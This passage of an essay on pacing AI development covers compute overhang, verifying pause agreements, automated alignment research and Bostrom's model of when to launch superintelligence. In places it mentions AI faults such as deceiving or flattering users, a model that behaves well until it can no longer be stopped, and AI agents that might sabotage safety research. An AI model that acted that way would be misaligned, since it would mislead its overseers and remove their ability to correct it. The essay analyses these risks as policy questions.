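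However, other technologies have helped produce more of themselves. Some reactors can make more nuclear fuel than they use, and recombinant DNA gave biologists tools for inventing further tools. Those loops ran slowly because each round needed new facilities or long experiments. AI that improves its own software might need neither. But if it needs ever larger experiments, a country that cheated on an agreement would have to build data centres that others could see, and AI would be more like nuclear technology.

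The size of the hidden project matters too. In the earlier illustration of an 18-month takeoff with λ at 0.5, a secret project with 1% of the leading developer's compute would move at a tenth of the speed and need 15 years, about as long as the Soviet secret lasted. With λ at 0.25, it would need less than five. A government that diverted compute equal to half the leading developer's would need only about 25 months with λ at 0.5. These figures assume that the project starts with equally good software and never gets more chips. On this basis, inspectors should probably worry most about a government that suddenly turns its large, declared data centres to forbidden research.

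The loop also affects when restraint has to begin. The United States had developed biological weapons for more than 25 years when Nixon gave them up, and the delay did not make them harder to destroy. An AI agreement that began after AI could do all the research would also have to keep existing systems from improving their own software, on every machine able to run them. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria avoided a similar problem by acting before any existed.

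Regulators can, however, leave a model on sale while forbidding its use in AI research, an option that weapons negotiators never had. Waiting periods and age limits would impose such a ban temporarily. But inspectors would then have to determine what a model was being used for, and in more than 50 years governments have not agreed on a way to check the purpose of biological research.

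## What a delay would gain and cost

Even an enforceable rule would achieve little if nobody used the extra time well. Amodei compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use the technology.

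### Why a month near human level might be worth more

Until an AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their findings will still hold for stronger ones. Once an AGI exists, they can run it in a closed environment, raise its abilities gradually, look for ways it fails and have it help with the research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the burst of progress he expects at that point a "safety windfall".

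In one of his scenarios, safety work before AGI cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5% a year. For the first three to four months after AGI arrives, it cuts the risk at a yearly rate of 70%, and for the next year at 25%. The rate then falls back to 5% and eventually to 2%, because researchers have already solved the easier problems. At these rates, a month of work removes about 0.4% of the remaining risk just before AGI arrives and about 9.5% just after, more than 20 times as much.

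Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. He also models a single finished system waiting for release. In a takeoff, a better system might arrive every few weeks, and what researchers learned about the last one might not apply to it.

### Whether AI can do the safety research

The gain from a delay would be largest if AI could do much of the safety work itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether AI can do such work, using research agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train another model out of ten common faults, one at a time. The faults included deceiving users, flattering them, and answering cleverly phrased dangerous requests. The agents' methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a separate test and to models up to 4.7 times as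 large. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field and were given up to eight hours each.

That comparison favours the agents because it sets their best methods against ideas the researchers had only one chance to propose. The faults were also well understood, and tests could show whether a fix had worked. But nobody has a reliable test for the fault that matters most in a takeoff, a model that behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

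*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could mislead people disastrously even if the AI is not trying to sabotage it. Suppose developers use each generation of AI to gather evidence that the next one is safe. Researchers would have to rely on indirect tests, and someone would have to judge the results as a whole. Those results would tend to be wrong in the same direction, because the AI agents share training and data and the people checking their work share biases.

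Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. An AI's errors may also be harder to spot than those of human researchers.

AI could produce safety research much faster than people can judge it, so a delay would be valuable mainly because it would give people time to check the work. Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. That is a reason to spread extra time across a takeoff instead of using it all in one halt.

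### Compute that builds up during a halt

A halt can make the takeoff that follows it faster. Suppose governments stop developers from building more capable models for three years, but companies keep building data centres, and the performance of the largest clusters grows 2.5-fold each year. When the halt ends, developers have about 16 times as much compute as when it began (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5). They can then go straight to a training run 16 times as large, skipping the intermediate models that they would otherwise have trained and that people could have learned from.

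They can also run far more automated researchers. In the growth model, 16 times the compute makes research about four times as fast when λ is 0.5. A takeoff that would have begun at once and lasted 18 months without the halt would last less than five months after the halt. Superhuman AI would arrive almost two years later, but society would have only a quarter of the time to respond once the takeoff began.

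Researchers may keep finding better algorithms during the halt, which could add to this overhang. Bostrom warns that, in the extreme case, a pause could last until dangerous models run on consumer hardware, which nobody could police. A limit on research compute creates an overhang even if nobody builds new chips. If a rule held research to a tenth of its normal compute, lifting the rule would immediately increase research compute tenfold.

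Governments could also restrict chips. If the largest clusters grew by a factor of only 1.25 a year, developers would have about twice their starting compute after three years, instead of 16 times. Slower growth in compute would delay dangerous AI by itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* estimated that if dangerous AI was five years away, freezing the size of the largest training runs would add about seven years. The estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs. If algorithmic progress slowed, as the commenter thought it eventually would, the delay would be longer.

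A government could also release the compute gradually. Suppose that when the halt ended, developers could use only as much compute as they had when it began, and this allowance then quadrupled each year. The total stock would still be growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, so the allowance would take almost six years to catch up. This works only if the government is still in control when the halt ends. An international agreement might collapse suddenly, and the AI Futures Project calls the compute that would then become available "dry tinder". The group added the threat of destroying data centres to Plan A because of this danger.

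### The case against delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure disease and reverse ageing. If he is right, each day's delay could lead to almost 170,000 deaths that would otherwise have been prevented. Lifland thinks Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and even that could mean several hundred thousand deaths. This holds even if medical trials are slow. If cures arrive ten years after superintelligence, delaying superintelligence by a year still delays the cures by a year.

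People who want to slow AI development can accept much of the argument that a delay could postpone medical cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Whether a delay is worth those deaths depends on how much it improves safety. About 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If every life counts equally, a year's delay saves more of the people alive today than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce a serious risk, the delay is easily worth it. A year's delay could not be worth it on this measure if the risk was only half a percent without the delay.

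People would also lose less from a delay if they could keep using existing AI for medicine. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and ideally to speed it up. But they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm badly designed regulation could do.

Another objection is that whoever grants permission to build AI gains power. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and make the world more totalitarian. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that someone would use AI to stage a coup. OpenAI argues that commercial competition limits the concentration of power. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), however, OpenAI's own proposal to limit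 superintelligence leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows why companies might fear political misuse. But an unrestrained race could also concentrate power in whichever company or government won it. The objection therefore bears more on how governments should slow AI than on whether they should.

Delay could also help states that do not comply. If enforcement is loose, Bostrom expects development to continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret programmes. If enforcement is tight everywhere, a temporary halt could become permanent, because no country would be left to continue development. Those in charge would rarely be very old or ill, so they might keep deciding it was safer to wait, and their successors might do the same.

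### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His model counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

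If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase average life expectancy unless the chance of failure was above 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the 97% threshold would fall to 33%.

Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In the version of the model where safety work cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, it pays to wait as long as the risk of catastrophe is above

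(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the chance with it (0.07%), and r is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. The waiting times in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column applies the formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% | Risk at which to launch |
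|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In the model, a long wait is best when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress. If safety hardly improves, people die during the wait and almost nothing is gained. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

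Bostrom's other assumptions can greatly change the best launch date. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. If, in addition, people value extra years less the more they already have, the best wait is 4.4 years. The best date also differs between people, since those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch.

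The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. A 2.5% yearly chance of dying would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom gets the 2.5% by spreading 40 years of life expectancy evenly, but most people's risk of death is low now and rises with age. With realistic death rates, if the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay would be roughly ten years instead of eight months.

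Counting future generations makes a larger difference. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger from AI against other threats to humanity's survival and found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. If those other threats had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and humanity's survival were the only aim, the same formula would give a wait of about 29 years in the earlier example, instead of eight months. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis and says that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

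In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations, because he is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65.

### Slowing early or late

Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the model includes a safety windfall, a period of fast safety progress, and AGI is assumed to be available now, the best pause at a risk of 20% or 50% is about 1.3 years, which is when that period ends. The best pause is less than four months at a risk of 5% and more than six years at 80%.

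If the decision-maker in the model can also choose the date of AGI, the best choice is often to bring it forward. For example, if the risk is 20% and AGI is otherwise five years away, the best course is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

Suppose a government can impose only 12 months of delay, and the risk starts at 20%. At the rates in Bostrom's scenario, a year of delay before AGI reduces the risk to 19%, while a year just after AGI arrives reduces it to about 11%. Saving the delay until after AGI would therefore be better even if the government had only a 12% chance of carrying it out. But if safety work after AGI cut the risk by only 10% a year, the later pause would need at least a 50% chance of happening to be the better choice.

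People who want to save the delay for later have to believe that governments will recognise the last stage before superintelligence and can act within weeks. The current systems must also be safe enough to study, and rivals must not overtake during the pause. The last condition is hard to meet. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But a 1.3-year pause would probably outlast both that lead and America's lead over China, so rivals would have to stop too.

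Bostrom thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Preparing such an agreement could take years, and rushing to AGI would leave less time to prepare.

People who want to slow down early have to believe that much of the danger comes before or soon after the automated coder, or that a later pause is unlikely. They also have to believe that today's models are similar enough to later ones for the safety research to carry over. If either belief is wrong, the government would use up part of its lead, and perhaps build up an overhang, for little benefit. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more.

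The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the automated coder. Some members think starting it now would clearly be good on average, while others think that would make little difference or help slightly. They all want to try a moderate version immediately, because early practice and precedent would make later restrictions easier to impose. They think the trial with the greatest direct benefit would be to make companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to safety research. This would slow AI only slightly, leaving most of the lead for a later pause.
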